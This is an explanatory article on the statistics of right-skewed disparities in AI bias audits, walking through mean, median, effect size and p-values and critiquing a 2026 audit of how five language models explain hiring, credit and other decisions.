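# Right-skewed disparities in AI outputs: why the mean and median differ and when extreme cases matter

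## What a right-skewed set of disparities is

A common way to test an AI system for bias is to give it two inputs that are identical except for a sign of the person's group, and compare the outputs. A tester might submit the same job application twice, first under a typically white name and then under a typically Black one. The difference between the two outputs is a disparity. A few hundred such comparisons produce a set of disparities, and often most of them are small and a few are very large. Statisticians call such a set right-skewed because, on a graph where size increases from left to right, the few large values stretch out to the right. The largest values, for example the worst 5%, form the tail.

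The shape matters because testers usually report a single average, and the average of a right-skewed set can be far from most of its values. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, reported this pattern in an audit of how five language models (programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt) explain decisions. Economists had found a similar pattern among human employers some years earlier. A long tail can come from serious bias against some people in some situations, or from causes unrelated to bias.

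### Measuring a disparity

The basic unit is the prompt pair, two prompts that are identical except for a group marker such as a name. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) represents the two prompts as T(C, a) and T(C, a'), where T is a template, C is the task and all the facts of the case, and a and a' are two groups.

The tester next needs a number for each response. Two pieces of free text will nearly always differ somewhere, so the standard in that paper is similar behaviour on the task rather than identical wording. The number can be a length in words, a rating, a probability, or a yes or no. If m is the number, the signed difference is m(B) − m(A). Its sign shows the direction of the difference, so −12 words means that group B received 12 fewer words. The absolute difference, |m(B) − m(A)|, is 12 whichever group received fewer words.

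For a yes-or-no decision, each absolute difference is either 0 or 1, and the average of these differences is the flip rate, the share of prompt pairs in which the decision changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models that grade call-centre workers from transcripts. They computed a flip rate for the yes-or-no judgements and a mean absolute difference for the scores. The flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. With so few differences equal to 1, each model's set of differences is strongly right-skewed and has a median of 0.

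Flip rates also miss changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the prompt changes, but whose answer is still yes.

A single response per prompt is weak evidence because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early language model, write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who was a baker, and did the same for an accountant. They scored how positive each continuation was from 0 to 1 and compared the two whole distributions using the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the gap between the two prompts' shares of continuations scoring above a cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs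 from 0 to 1. For the baker and the accountant, it was 0.13.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They asked 11 models to assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels, ran both versions of each call 30 times, and subtracted one version's average priority level from the other's. The call's opening and closing phrases varied from run to run, but both versions received the same phrases each time so that the effect of the phrasing would cancel out.

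### The mean, the median and the worst case

The mean of a set of disparities is their sum divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value when they are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle values if there is an even number of them. The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean.

An invented system, X, has ten disparities of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 30 points. The mean is 5 and the median is 2. Eight values are below the mean and only one is above it. The table compares X with two other invented systems that have the same mean.

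| System | Ten disparities, in points | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 30 | 5 | 2 | 8.4 | 30 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Z | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 12 |

A company about to deploy one of these systems can estimate the total disparity from the mean. If the test cases resemble the real ones, a thousand cases will produce about 5,000 points of disparity under any of the three. The median gives the typical case, which is 2 points under X and Z and 5 under Y. The company cannot get the worst case even from both numbers together, because X and Z have the same mean and median but their largest disparities are 30 and 12. If the 30 in X were 300, the mean would rise to 32 and the median would still be 2.

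The standard deviation does distinguish X from Z, and when a report omits it, a reader can sometimes calculate a lower bound from the mean and median. According to a statistics page from East Carolina University, the mean and median never differ by more than one standard deviation, so a published mean of 5 and median of 2 imply a standard deviation of at least 3. This bound is weak (the true figure for X is 8.4), but it requires no other data.

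Skewness, the measure of skew, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetrical set and about 2.6 for X. Cubing gives extreme values much more weight. Von Hippel (2005) suggests thinking of skew in terms of a few large values that raise the mean, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and, most of all, the skewness.

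As a rule of thumb, right skew puts the mean above the median. Many textbooks teach this rule, but von Hippel shows that it often fails when a variable takes only a few values. For example, the number of adults in American households is right-skewed, yet its mean is below its median. The same could happen in an audit that uses a coarse scale. Suppose that, of 100 prompt pairs, 40 show no difference, 50 differ by one level, 7 by two levels and 3 by three. The long tail is on the right, but the mean is 0.73 and the median is 1. A mean below the median therefore does not rule out a tail of bad cases.

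"Heavy-tailed" is a stricter term than "right-skewed", though people often confuse the two. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution, where each further step of a given size cuts the remaining share by the same factor. For example, if half of all disparities in an exponential distribution exceed 10 points, a quarter exceed 20 and an eighth exceed 30. Scores with fixed limits can be badly skewed, as flip rates show, but they cannot be heavy-tailed. If a sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, no disparity can exceed 1. Even word counts usually have a ceiling, because operators cap the length of a response.

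### One prompt pair, one group pair, one person

The 30-point disparity in system X is a finding about one prompt pair, not about two groups. A group pair is two groups compared over many prompts, such as Muslim and Christian applicants, and the natural measure for it is the average signed difference. Suppose the 30-point disparity went against group B, while the other nine, which add up to 20 points, all went against group A. The signed average is then 1 point against group B, although group A did worse in nine comparisons out of ten. System Y has no extreme prompt pair, but if its ten 5-point disparities all go against the same group, the signed average is 5 points, and Y is much worse for that group than X.

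Huang and colleagues measured the two levels separately. Their prompt-pair metric averages the distance between the two versions of a sentence over all templates, and their group metric compares all the outputs for one group with the outputs for the whole test set. If half the templates favoured men and half favoured women by the same amount, the prompt-pair metric would be large but the group metric could be close to zero.

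Economists studying human employers have worked out in some detail how much one extreme result can prove about a group pair. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, analysed experiments in which researchers send fictitious applications to real job openings. An employer might receive two applications under distinctively white names and two under distinctively Black names, and call back only the two with white names. This is the most lopsided result possible with two callbacks. But there are six ways to choose two applications out of four, so an employer who ignores race and calls back two applicants will produce this result one time in six.

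The result is weak evidence on its own but stronger when combined with results from many other employers. In an experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, the white-only result made up 34% of the cases with two callbacks, about twice the 1/6 expected by chance. Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers with two callbacks ignored race. By Bayes' rule, the share of non-discriminators among those who called only the two white applicants is at most 1/6 × 0.56 / 0.34, or about 27%. That estimate relies mostly on data from the other employers in the experiment. An audit of an AI system has an advantage because the tester can rerun the same prompt pair as often as the budget allows.

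A small test can also miss discrimination. Kline and Walters point out that many discriminating employers will show no gap because they would turn down all the fictitious applicants.

The effect on an individual person is a third level, and the other two don't determine it. A real applicant receives one output and never sees the version that a person of another group would have received. How much the difference matters to that applicant depends on what the score is used for. In the police-dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues numbered the priority levels from 1 to 5. Moves from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 each count as one point, but level 4 is the one at which officers are needed immediately. The law also treats individual cases differently from overall patterns. Kline and Walters note that courts typically ask whether a particular plaintiff suffered discrimination, while their own methods serve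 a regulator who wants to know whether an employer systematically treats groups differently.

### Skew that comes from dropping the sign

Auditors often work with absolute differences because signed differences in opposite directions cancel when averaged, which can make a system with large differences in both directions look perfect. However, taking absolute values produces right skew even when the signed differences have none.

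If the signed differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s, there is no bias between the groups. Neither comes out ahead on average, and each comes out ahead in half the pairs. Dropping the sign folds the left half of the curve onto the right half. The result, a half-normal distribution, is highest at zero and has a single tail on the right. Its mean is s√(2/π), or 0.80s, its median is 0.67s, and its standard deviation is 0.60s. If s is 10 words, the audit's mean disparity will be 8.0 words and its median 6.7. The mean is 1.18 times the median for any value of s.

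The mean of a set of absolute differences is normally somewhat higher than the median. A positive mean absolute difference isn't a sign of bias either, because it will be positive whenever outputs vary.

Absolute differences are also rather insensitive to bias when it exists. If the bell curve shifts by half a standard deviation, one group does worse in about 69% of pairs. The signed average moves from zero to 0.5s, which any reasonable test would detect given enough pairs, but the average absolute difference rises only from 0.80s to 0.90s.

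Two other distributions help in judging whether a ratio of mean to median is large. The ratio is 1.44 for an exponential distribution and exp(v/2) for a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the disparity follows a bell curve with variance v. The next table also gives the disparity that only one pair in a hundred exceeds.

| Distribution of absolute differences | Mean ÷ median | Disparity exceeded by 1 pair in 100 ÷ median | Heavy-tailed? |
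|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 1.18 | 3.8 | No |
| Exponential | 1.44 | 6.6 | No |
| Lognormal, v = 1 | 1.65 | 10 | Yes |
| Lognormal, v = 2 | 2.72 | 27 | Yes |

A ratio well above 1.18 means that folding a single bell curve centred on zero cannot account for the data, but it doesn't show what does. The ratio also can't identify a heavy tail. A lognormal distribution with v = 0.1 is heavy-tailed by the strict definition, but its ratio is only 1.05.

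### Where a long tail comes from

A right skew is most worrying when it comes from a real effect confined to a few situations. Guey and colleagues found something close to this in their 15 pairs of emergency calls, which covered religious appearance, gender and race in English and Mandarin Chinese. Disparities appeared systematically when the call left the severity of the incident unclear, and largely disappeared when its content settled the priority. An average over all 15 pairs mixes calls where the group marker mattered with calls where it hardly could.

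Human employers show the same concentration. In the experiments that Kline and Walters analysed, the standard deviation of the gap in callback rates across employers was roughly twice the mean gap. Most employers barely discriminated, and a few did so heavily. The published version, *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021), estimates that only 17% of employers discriminate by race. The average gap in the experiment behind that estimate was 2.6 percentage points, so if the other 83% of employers have no gap, those who discriminate must have an average gap of about 15 points. A later study by Kline, Rose and Walters found that the fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

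Pooling can produce a tail without any such effect. Suppose nine tenths of the prompt pairs in a test come from tasks where the signed differences scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one tenth come from a task where the standard deviation is 50. Neither kind of task favours a group, and the absolute differences within each have the half-normal mean-to-median ratio of 1.18. The pooled absolute differences have a mean of 7.6 and a median of 3.8, a ratio of 2.0. Pooling a steady model with an erratic one has the same effect. Breaking the results down by model and by task is easy, and testers should do it before they discuss outliers.

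Random variation adds its own tail, through folding and in other ways. Testers often set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero to try to get identical answers, but the answers sometimes still differ. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated the same prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from GPT-4o mini and 9% from Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024.

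This variation is uneven. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it in the probabilities that models assign to the next piece of text, and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, likewise describes the variation left at temperature zero as limited to the few items on which a model is almost evenly split between two options. Most repeated prompts will therefore show little or no difference and a few will show a large one, so noise alone can produce a right-skewed set of disparities. Auditors need to know this noise floor, the disparity that appears when nothing relevant has changed, before they can interpret larger disparities.

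This complicates the police-dispatch result. Both a group marker and chance are most able to change the outcome in borderline cases, so finding the large disparities there doesn't show which one caused them. Repeating the test helps, because a real effect should keep its direction from run to run and a chance difference should not.

Scores that jump are the remaining source of right skew. If a system answers yes whenever its probability of yes is above one half, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 produces the largest possible disparity, while a much bigger fall from 0.95 to 0.85 produces none. Word counts can jump in a similar way when a model sometimes replies in one line and sometimes in several paragraphs. If the yes or no exists only in the tester's scoring, the underlying probabilities are the better measure. If it is the system's actual decision, the jump should count in full, because the applicant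 gets a different decision however small the change in probability.

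## An audit of how five language models explain decisions

When a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an application, a language model may write the explanation the applicant receives. In an audit published in May 2026, Veldanda tested whether models explain decisions equally well to people in different groups. Veldanda published means, medians and effect sizes for eight measures, so readers can work out much of the shape of the disparities and check which conclusions the statistics support.

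Veldanda wrote 80 prompt templates about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each template produced one pair of prompts, and five models answered every pair, giving 400 pairs of responses. The models were Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which are available only through their developers' services, and Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS 120B and LLaMA 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The two prompts differ in race in 145 of the 400 pairs, in gender in 105, in age in 75 and in religion (Muslim or Christian) in 40. The other 35 are intersectional, which means the prompts differ in more than one of these attributes.

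Four of the eight measures are simple to describe. Verbosity is the number of words in the explanation. Elaboration is the number of separate points it makes. Vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total. Reading level is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of how many years of American schooling a reader needs.

The other measures use word lists or compare texts. Sentiment comes from VADER, a program that looks up emotionally coloured words and rates a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Hedging density is the total weight of expressions of doubt, each weighted between 1 ("generally") and 3 ("unclear"), relative to the length of the text. Domain-term density does the same for a list of about 25 professional terms per field, such as "collateral" for credit. The last measure, which Veldanda calls the Explanation Faithfulness Proxy, compares a model's explanations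 of opposite decisions, such as an acceptance and a rejection. A disparity in this measure means the explanation changes more with the decision for one group than for the other.

### The shape of the disparities

Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two responses in every prompt pair, on every measure. The first, second and fourth columns of figures below are Veldanda's, and the ratio and standard deviation are calculated from them.

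| Measure | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median | Reported effect size | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (words) | 29.89 | 13.50 | 2.21 | 0.457 | 65.4 |
| Elaboration (points) | 3.74 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 0.771 | 4.85 |
| Sentiment | 0.364 | 0.078 | 4.67 | 0.675 | 0.539 |
| Hedging density | 0.0096 | 0.0059 | 1.63 | 0.810 | 0.0119 |
| Reading level (grades) | 2.026 | 1.289 | 1.57 | 0.856 | 2.37 |
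| Vocabulary variety | 0.0454 | 0.0270 | 1.68 | 0.590 | 0.0769 |
| Domain-term density | 0.0114 | 0.0074 | 1.54 | 0.774 | 0.0147 |
| Faithfulness proxy | 0.126 | 0.041 | 3.07 | 0.573 | 0.220 |

Veldanda notes that the mean is well above the median on all eight measures and concludes that most pairs differ moderately while a few differ extremely. Veldanda calls these outliers "a deployment concern independent of average behaviour", because a model with a moderate average can still give very unequal explanations for some pairs of groups.

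The first half of this claim is right. All eight mean-to-median ratios are above 1.18, the ratio for a bell curve centred on zero once the signs are dropped, so dropping the signs of such a curve cannot explain any of them. The second half is harder to judge from the table. Each extreme value comes from one prompt pair answered by one model, and the table doesn't show whether the difference would recur if the prompt were repeated or the template changed.

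The standard deviations come from the effect sizes. Veldanda's effect size is the mean of the absolute differences divided by their standard deviation, so for verbosity the standard deviation is 29.89 / 0.457, or about 65 words. The mean and median alone would only have shown that it was at least 16 words. A standard deviation more than twice the mean suggests that some disparities are very large.

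A lognormal distribution approximates the verbosity differences reasonably well. The mean-to-median ratio of 2.21 corresponds to a log-scale variance v of 1.59, which predicts a standard deviation of 59 words, fairly close to the actual 65. Under this distribution, one pair in twenty would differ by more than about 107 words, and one in a hundred by more than about 250. The 5% of pairs with the largest differences would account for roughly 35% of the total verbosity disparity. These figures are estimates from the fitted distribution, not counts of Veldanda's pairs.

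The same curve fits the sentiment data badly. A ratio of 4.67 would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7, three times the actual figure. It would also imply that one pair in a hundred differs by more than 4.6, although the largest possible difference on a scale from −1 to 1 is 2.

A two-part description works better. Suppose a share p of the pairs differ by an amount D and the rest do not differ at all. The mean is then pD and the average square is pD². The average square also equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, which is 0.423 here, so D is about 1.2 and p is about 0.31. About three pairs in ten therefore differ by more than half the scale, and the rest hardly differ. Other distributions could produce the same three numbers, but any of them must put many pairs close to zero and a sizeable minority far from it.

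With three pairs in ten affected, an auditor who read twenty pairs at random would probably find about six, so this is a different problem from a rare outlier. The scoring may also exaggerate the differences in these pairs. VADER adds up the scores of individual words and then compresses the sum x into x / √(x² + 15). A text with a sum of 3 scores 0.61 and one with a sum of −3 scores −0.61, so a handful of words can move an explanation from clearly positive to clearly negative. Explanations of refusals probably contain both favourable and unfavourable words, and many of them may have sums near zero, where the sign changes.

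### What the effect sizes and p-values measure

Veldanda judges how large the disparities are mainly by their effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. By this standard, the disparity in reading level is large and that in verbosity is small. Veldanda concludes that style and expressions of certainty vary more between groups than length or sentiment.

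Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense for signed differences, because their average measures a consistent gap between the groups and their standard deviation measures the variation against which to judge that gap. The average of absolute differences already includes that variation. If the signed differences are unbiased normal noise with standard deviation s, their absolute values follow a half-normal distribution with a mean of 0.80s and a standard deviation of 0.60s. The effect size is then 1.32 for any s, which is well into the "large" range and higher than all eight of Veldanda's results.

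A longer tail then makes the effect size smaller, because extreme values increase the standard deviation more than the mean. The three invented systems in the previous section each have a mean disparity of 5 points. System X, which has one disparity of 30, has an effect size of 0.6. System Z, whose largest disparity is 12, has an effect size of 1.1. System Y, in which every disparity is exactly 5, has an infinite effect size. In Veldanda's table, verbosity has the lowest effect size because its tail is long relative to its mean. An auditor who used effect size to decide which disparities to investigate first would put verbosity last.

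The ranking of groups has the same weakness, because a high effect size can simply mean that the disparities are similar in size. Religion ranks first in Veldanda's comparison, with an average effect size of 0.822, though Veldanda warns that this rests on only eight templates. Religion also has the only two effect sizes above 1, at 1.073 for elaboration and 1.186 for reading level, but both are below the 1.32 that pure noise would produce. Veldanda doesn't count religion as the worst group on any of the eight measures, which is hard to reconcile with these effect sizes.

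The p-values, all under 10⁻⁶², come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. According to the documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero. If neither group does better, about half of the ranks should belong to positive differences.

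Absolute differences cannot be symmetric about zero unless all of them are zero. With 400 positive values, all the ranks are positive and add up to 80,200. Under symmetry, the expected sum is 40,100, with a standard deviation of about 2,314. A sum of 80,200 is 17.3 standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Veldanda reports 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for four of the eight measures. The p-values for measures such as elaboration are somewhat larger, as expected if a few dozen pairs showed no difference and dropped out of the ranking.

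So the p-values mostly reflect how many pairs differ at all. Sending the same prompt twice, with the same name in it, would have given nearly the same p-values as long as the two responses usually differed a little. Veldanda also reports that all 40 combinations of group and measure are significant, and takes the result for the intersectional pairs as evidence that the pattern extends to them. But these results were almost certain to be significant, because even 35 positive values put the test statistic 5.2 standard deviations above its expected value.

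The main table cannot separate a group effect from ordinary variation in the output, so the models may still treat groups differently. Each template produced only one comparison per model, and the study has no control, such as a repeated or paraphrased prompt, to measure how much the output varies when the group stays the same.

### Half of the verbosity disparity comes from one model

Veldanda also reports results by model, and differences between the models account for a good part of the tail. Qwen3 32B has a mean verbosity disparity of 74.0 words, 5.9 times that of LLaMA 3.3 70B. Each model answered 80 of the 400 pairs, so Qwen3 accounts for about half of the study's total verbosity disparity (74.0 of 149.5, the sum of the five models' means). The other four models average 18.9 words, so a company that uses one of them would learn little about its model from the pooled mean of 29.9.

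Disparity on the faithfulness proxy also comes largely from a single model, this time GPT-OSS 120B. Its mean disparity is 0.344, a little over half of the total, and rises to 0.503 in the legal templates.

Pooling the models can by itself lengthen the tail. If the absolute differences were half-normal, with a mean of 74.0 words for Qwen3 and 18.9 for the other four models, the combined set would have a mean-to-median ratio of about 1.56 and a standard deviation of about 36 words. The actual ratio is 2.21, and the actual standard deviation is 65 words. Pooling accounts for some of the skew, but at least one model must have a long tail of its own.

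Veldanda looked at individual pairs and found that Qwen3 sometimes explains its decision in fewer than ten words for one group and in several detailed paragraphs for the other, in the same scenario. Veldanda doesn't claim to know why, but mentions training data and later fine-tuning as possible causes of the differences between models.

The limit on response length is another possible cause. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before its answer unless the user turns this off. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and removed the reasoning before measuring. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, a modest difference in its length would produce a much larger proportional difference in the length of the explanation. A response that used 350 tokens for reasoning would have 162 left for the explanation, or about 120 words, while one that used 500 would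 have 12 left, or about nine words.

Veldanda does not report this, but the developers' instructions make the inference plausible. On the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for publishing AI models, the developers say that reasoning is on by default and recommend allowing 32,768 tokens for most queries, 64 times Veldanda's limit. They also warn against always choosing the most likely next token, as the model does at the temperature of zero used in Veldanda's test, because this can lead to endless repetition. Repetition during reasoning would use up the token allowance even sooner.

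Veldanda ran Qwen3 and GPT-OSS through Groq, a company that hosts models for other developers. Groq's *Reasoning* documentation treats reasoning as part of the token output and warns that even the default limit of 1,024 tokens may be too low for complex reasoning. Groq's *Qwen 3 32B* page describes a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode for the Qwen3 model in the study, so a tester could have switched its reasoning off.

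Other researchers have measured the same failure. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family, with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and the answers had a length of zero. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with reasoning on often reached the token limit before answering, and that their scores fell on three of six tests. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, found that two of the eleven models in their study of disputed inventions often used up their allowance before answering. After the researchers turned off reasoning for those two models and collected the responses again, nearly all the answers were complete.

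Qwen3's results are also consistent with cut-off answers. It ranks worst on verbosity, elaboration, hedging density, vocabulary variety and domain-term density, and a cut-off answer would affect all five. A nine-word fragment makes one point at most. It probably repeats no word, so its vocabulary variety is close to 1, and a single hedge or professional term gives it a very high hedging or domain-term density. If a few pairs contained such fragments, Qwen3 would seem to have five separate problems when it had only one.

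Some of the arithmetic fits less well. If the other four models' differences are half-normal and most of Qwen3's pairs look like theirs, about 12 of Qwen3's 80 pairs would need gaps of around 400 words to produce the study's overall standard deviation of 65 words. But a limit of 512 tokens allows only about 380 words of English, even if the model uses none of them for reasoning. So either the other models also have some very large gaps, or the step that removed the reasoning sometimes failed. Such a step usually looks for markers at the beginning and end of the reasoning, and a response cut off during its reasoning has no end marker. If the software left the unfinished reasoning in place, the study would have counted it as a long explanation.

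GPT-OSS must usually have finished within the limit, since the average of 18.9 words for the four models other than Qwen3 is hard to reconcile with frequent cut-offs. This too complicates the idea that the limit is to blame for the disparities, because GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers and has the second-highest disparities in the study.

Nothing in Veldanda's results or seven stated limitations rules out the token limit as the cause of Qwen3's nearly empty explanations. An easy test would be to run Qwen3's 80 pairs again with reasoning off, or with a limit of several thousand tokens, and see whether the nearly empty explanations disappear. Verma recommends that every evaluation report the share of responses that reached the limit, the lengths of the responses, and, for reasoning models, separate counts of reasoning and answer tokens.

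Whether the token limit causes Qwen3's tail affects what a company should do. As a practical step, Veldanda most strongly recommends choosing a model with low disparities, and names GPT-4.1 and LLaMA 3.3 70B as the best of the five. If the token limit is the cause, changing that one setting could remove the tail. The disparity would still be real for applicants whose bank used the same setting, because they would get a sentence fragment as the reason for a refusal. Whether it would also be discrimination depends on whether one group gets fragments more often than the other.

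### Which group gets the worse explanation

Veldanda's signed differences are more directly relevant to this than anything in the main table. A positive difference means that the female, minority, older or Muslim version scored higher.

| Comparison | Prompt pairs | Verbosity (words) | Approximate standard error (words) | Elaboration (points) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female against male | 105 | +17.3 | 7.0 | +1.25 | +0.01 |
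| Racial minority against white | 145 | −2.2 | 6.0 | +0.44 | +0.01 |
| Older against younger | 75 | −2.6 | 8.3 | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Muslim against Christian | 40 | −14.2 | 11.4 | −1.55 | +0.04 |
| Intersectional | 35 | +3.5 | 12.2 | +0.23 | +0.01 |

The standard errors in the table were calculated for this report, not taken from Veldanda. They show how far an average of this many pairs would typically fall from its true value by chance. Signed and absolute differences have the same root mean square, because squaring removes the sign, and for verbosity it is about 72 words. Dividing 72 by the square root of the number of pairs gives the standard error. The calculation assumes that the spread is the same in every comparison and that the pairs are independent. Independence is doubtful because all five models answered the same templates and the 40 religion pairs come from eight scenarios, so the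 true uncertainty may well be larger.

Most of the disparity disappears when the differences are averaged with their signs. Over all 400 pairs, the signed average for verbosity is about +2 words, compared with an absolute average of 29.9. The race result, −2.2 words, is well within one standard error of zero, even though the minority applicant got the shorter explanation in 55% of pairs. The contrast is even greater for sentiment, where about three pairs in ten seem to differ by more than half of the scale, but no comparison has a signed average above 0.04. Chance would produce large differences that cancel like this, but opposite biases in different scenarios could also cancel.

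The gender result is the clearest exception. Women received explanations that were 17.3 words longer on average, about two and a half standard errors from zero, and longer in 60% of pairs. They also received 1.25 more points. Veldanda marks both results as significant in a sign test, which uses only the number of pairs that go each way. So the best-supported difference in length favours women, if a longer explanation is a better one. Veldanda observes that the longer explanations were not more positive in tone.

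Veldanda gives more attention to the religion result. Muslim applicants received shorter explanations in 65% of pairs and fewer points in 62%, and Veldanda suggests that their explanations are less thoroughly reasoned. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. Sixty-five per cent of 40 pairs is 26, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The result for elaboration has a p-value of 0.032, but it is one of 25 signed results (five comparisons on five measures). Four of these are significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The elaboration result would no longer be significant if Veldanda applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests at once, to these 25 results as in the main analysis.

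Because of the long tail, a few pairs could also account for this average. An average of −14.2 words over 40 pairs is a total difference of 568 words, and three pairs with gaps of about 190 words would be enough to produce it. Qwen3 answered eight of the 40 pairs. If three of its explanations for Muslim applicants happened to stop after a few words, those three could account for the whole difference in length. Signed results for each model would show whether the difference comes mainly from Qwen3, but the table combines all five models.

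These results also do not match the legal concern that Veldanda raises. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent, and Veldanda argues that a company might satisfy the letter of this rule but not its spirit if its model gave minority groups shorter, more negative or less specific explanations. The worry is reasonable in general, but in all five comparisons in this study, the signed sentiment is very slightly more positive for the minority group and the signed difference in domain-term density rounds to zero.

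A later study, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), found differences in explanations that had a consistent direction. The researchers had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. They then changed only one attribute, such as sex or race, and compared the explanations in pairs, keeping the sign of each difference. Random differences cancel in this comparison, so it can detect a consistent effect without a separate estimate of the noise.

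Only six differences in sentiment remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The clearest was in GPT-4.1's explanations to students, where relabelling girls as boys lowered the average sentiment from 0.44 to 0.36. This consistent effect of 0.08 is much smaller than Veldanda's absolute average of 0.364. The comparison is rough because Van den Bulck and colleagues used a different word list from Veldanda's, although both scales run from −1 to 1.

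The same study has a clear example of a difference in content that does come from the group marker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law-school applicants that race and gender had played no part in the decision, but only 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimer left less room for the facts of the case. Explanations with it covered 10.7% of the secondary facts, compared with 23.6% without it. Most applicants in both groups got no disclaimer, and about three quarters of those who did were non-white. The disclaimers don't account for the whole loss, however. Non-white applicants' explanations covered 28.0% of the secondary facts on average when the prompt didn't disclose race and 14.7% when it did. That is a drop of nearly half, whereas halving the coverage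 for the 38% with a disclaimer would lower the average by only about a fifth.

### Instructions to be fair

Veldanda also tried to reduce the disparities with two added instructions, a "blind" one to disregard demographic information and a "fairness" one. The tests covered GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B, the two models with the highest disparities. Six of the 32 comparisons (eight measures × two models × two instructions) showed a significant reduction.

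Four of the six reductions were in the faithfulness proxy. The blind instruction reduced GPT-OSS's disparity from 0.344 to 0.018 and Qwen3's from 0.128 to 0.028, and the fairness instruction had similar effects. These are reductions of 78% to 95%. Veldanda notes that the explanations may have begun to follow the decision equally closely for both groups, or may have become so generic that they hardly followed it for anyone. The proxy gives the same result in both cases, and the study had no human raters who could have told them apart. The other two reductions were in GPT-OSS's elaboration, where the average disparity fell from about 4.2 points to about 3.2 with the blind instruction and 3.1 with the fairness instruction.

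Neither instruction significantly reduced the disparities in verbosity, sentiment, hedging, reading level, vocabulary variety or domain terms. Qwen3's verbosity disparity rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words under the blind instruction, but the increase was not significant. With a tail this long, an average over 80 pairs is very imprecise. Based on the pooled figures, the standard deviation of Qwen3's differences could be as high as about 140 words. If it were that high in both conditions, the standard error of the change would be about 22 words, and the 27-word increase would be little more than one standard error.

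Veldanda hypothesizes that pre-training builds stylistic inequalities into the models, so that only further training can remove them. The failure of the instructions is consistent with this hypothesis, which Veldanda says needs more work. A simpler possibility is that most of the verbosity disparity comes from random variation and a token limit. An instruction to disregard the applicant's group can only remove differences that the group causes, so it would leave most of this disparity in place, and its failure would be weak evidence about pre-training. An added instruction might also give Qwen3 more to reason about and use up more of its 512 tokens, which would fit the increase to 101.1 words, though that is speculation.

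## Re-testing bias findings against harmless paraphrases

Swapping "he" for "she" in a medical question changes the patient's gender, but language models sometimes change their answers after any small edit. Yang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a gender swap is evidence of sensitivity to gender only if it changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size does. Most audits, including Veldanda's audit of explanations, lack this comparison. When Yang and colleagues applied it to several published tests of bias, most of the apparent effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase, but one was clearly larger.

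Their first example uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They selected 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter, and swapped all the gendered words. A small DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference is significant (p = 0.04), so gender probably affects the larger model, though much less than the raw figure of 7.4% suggests.

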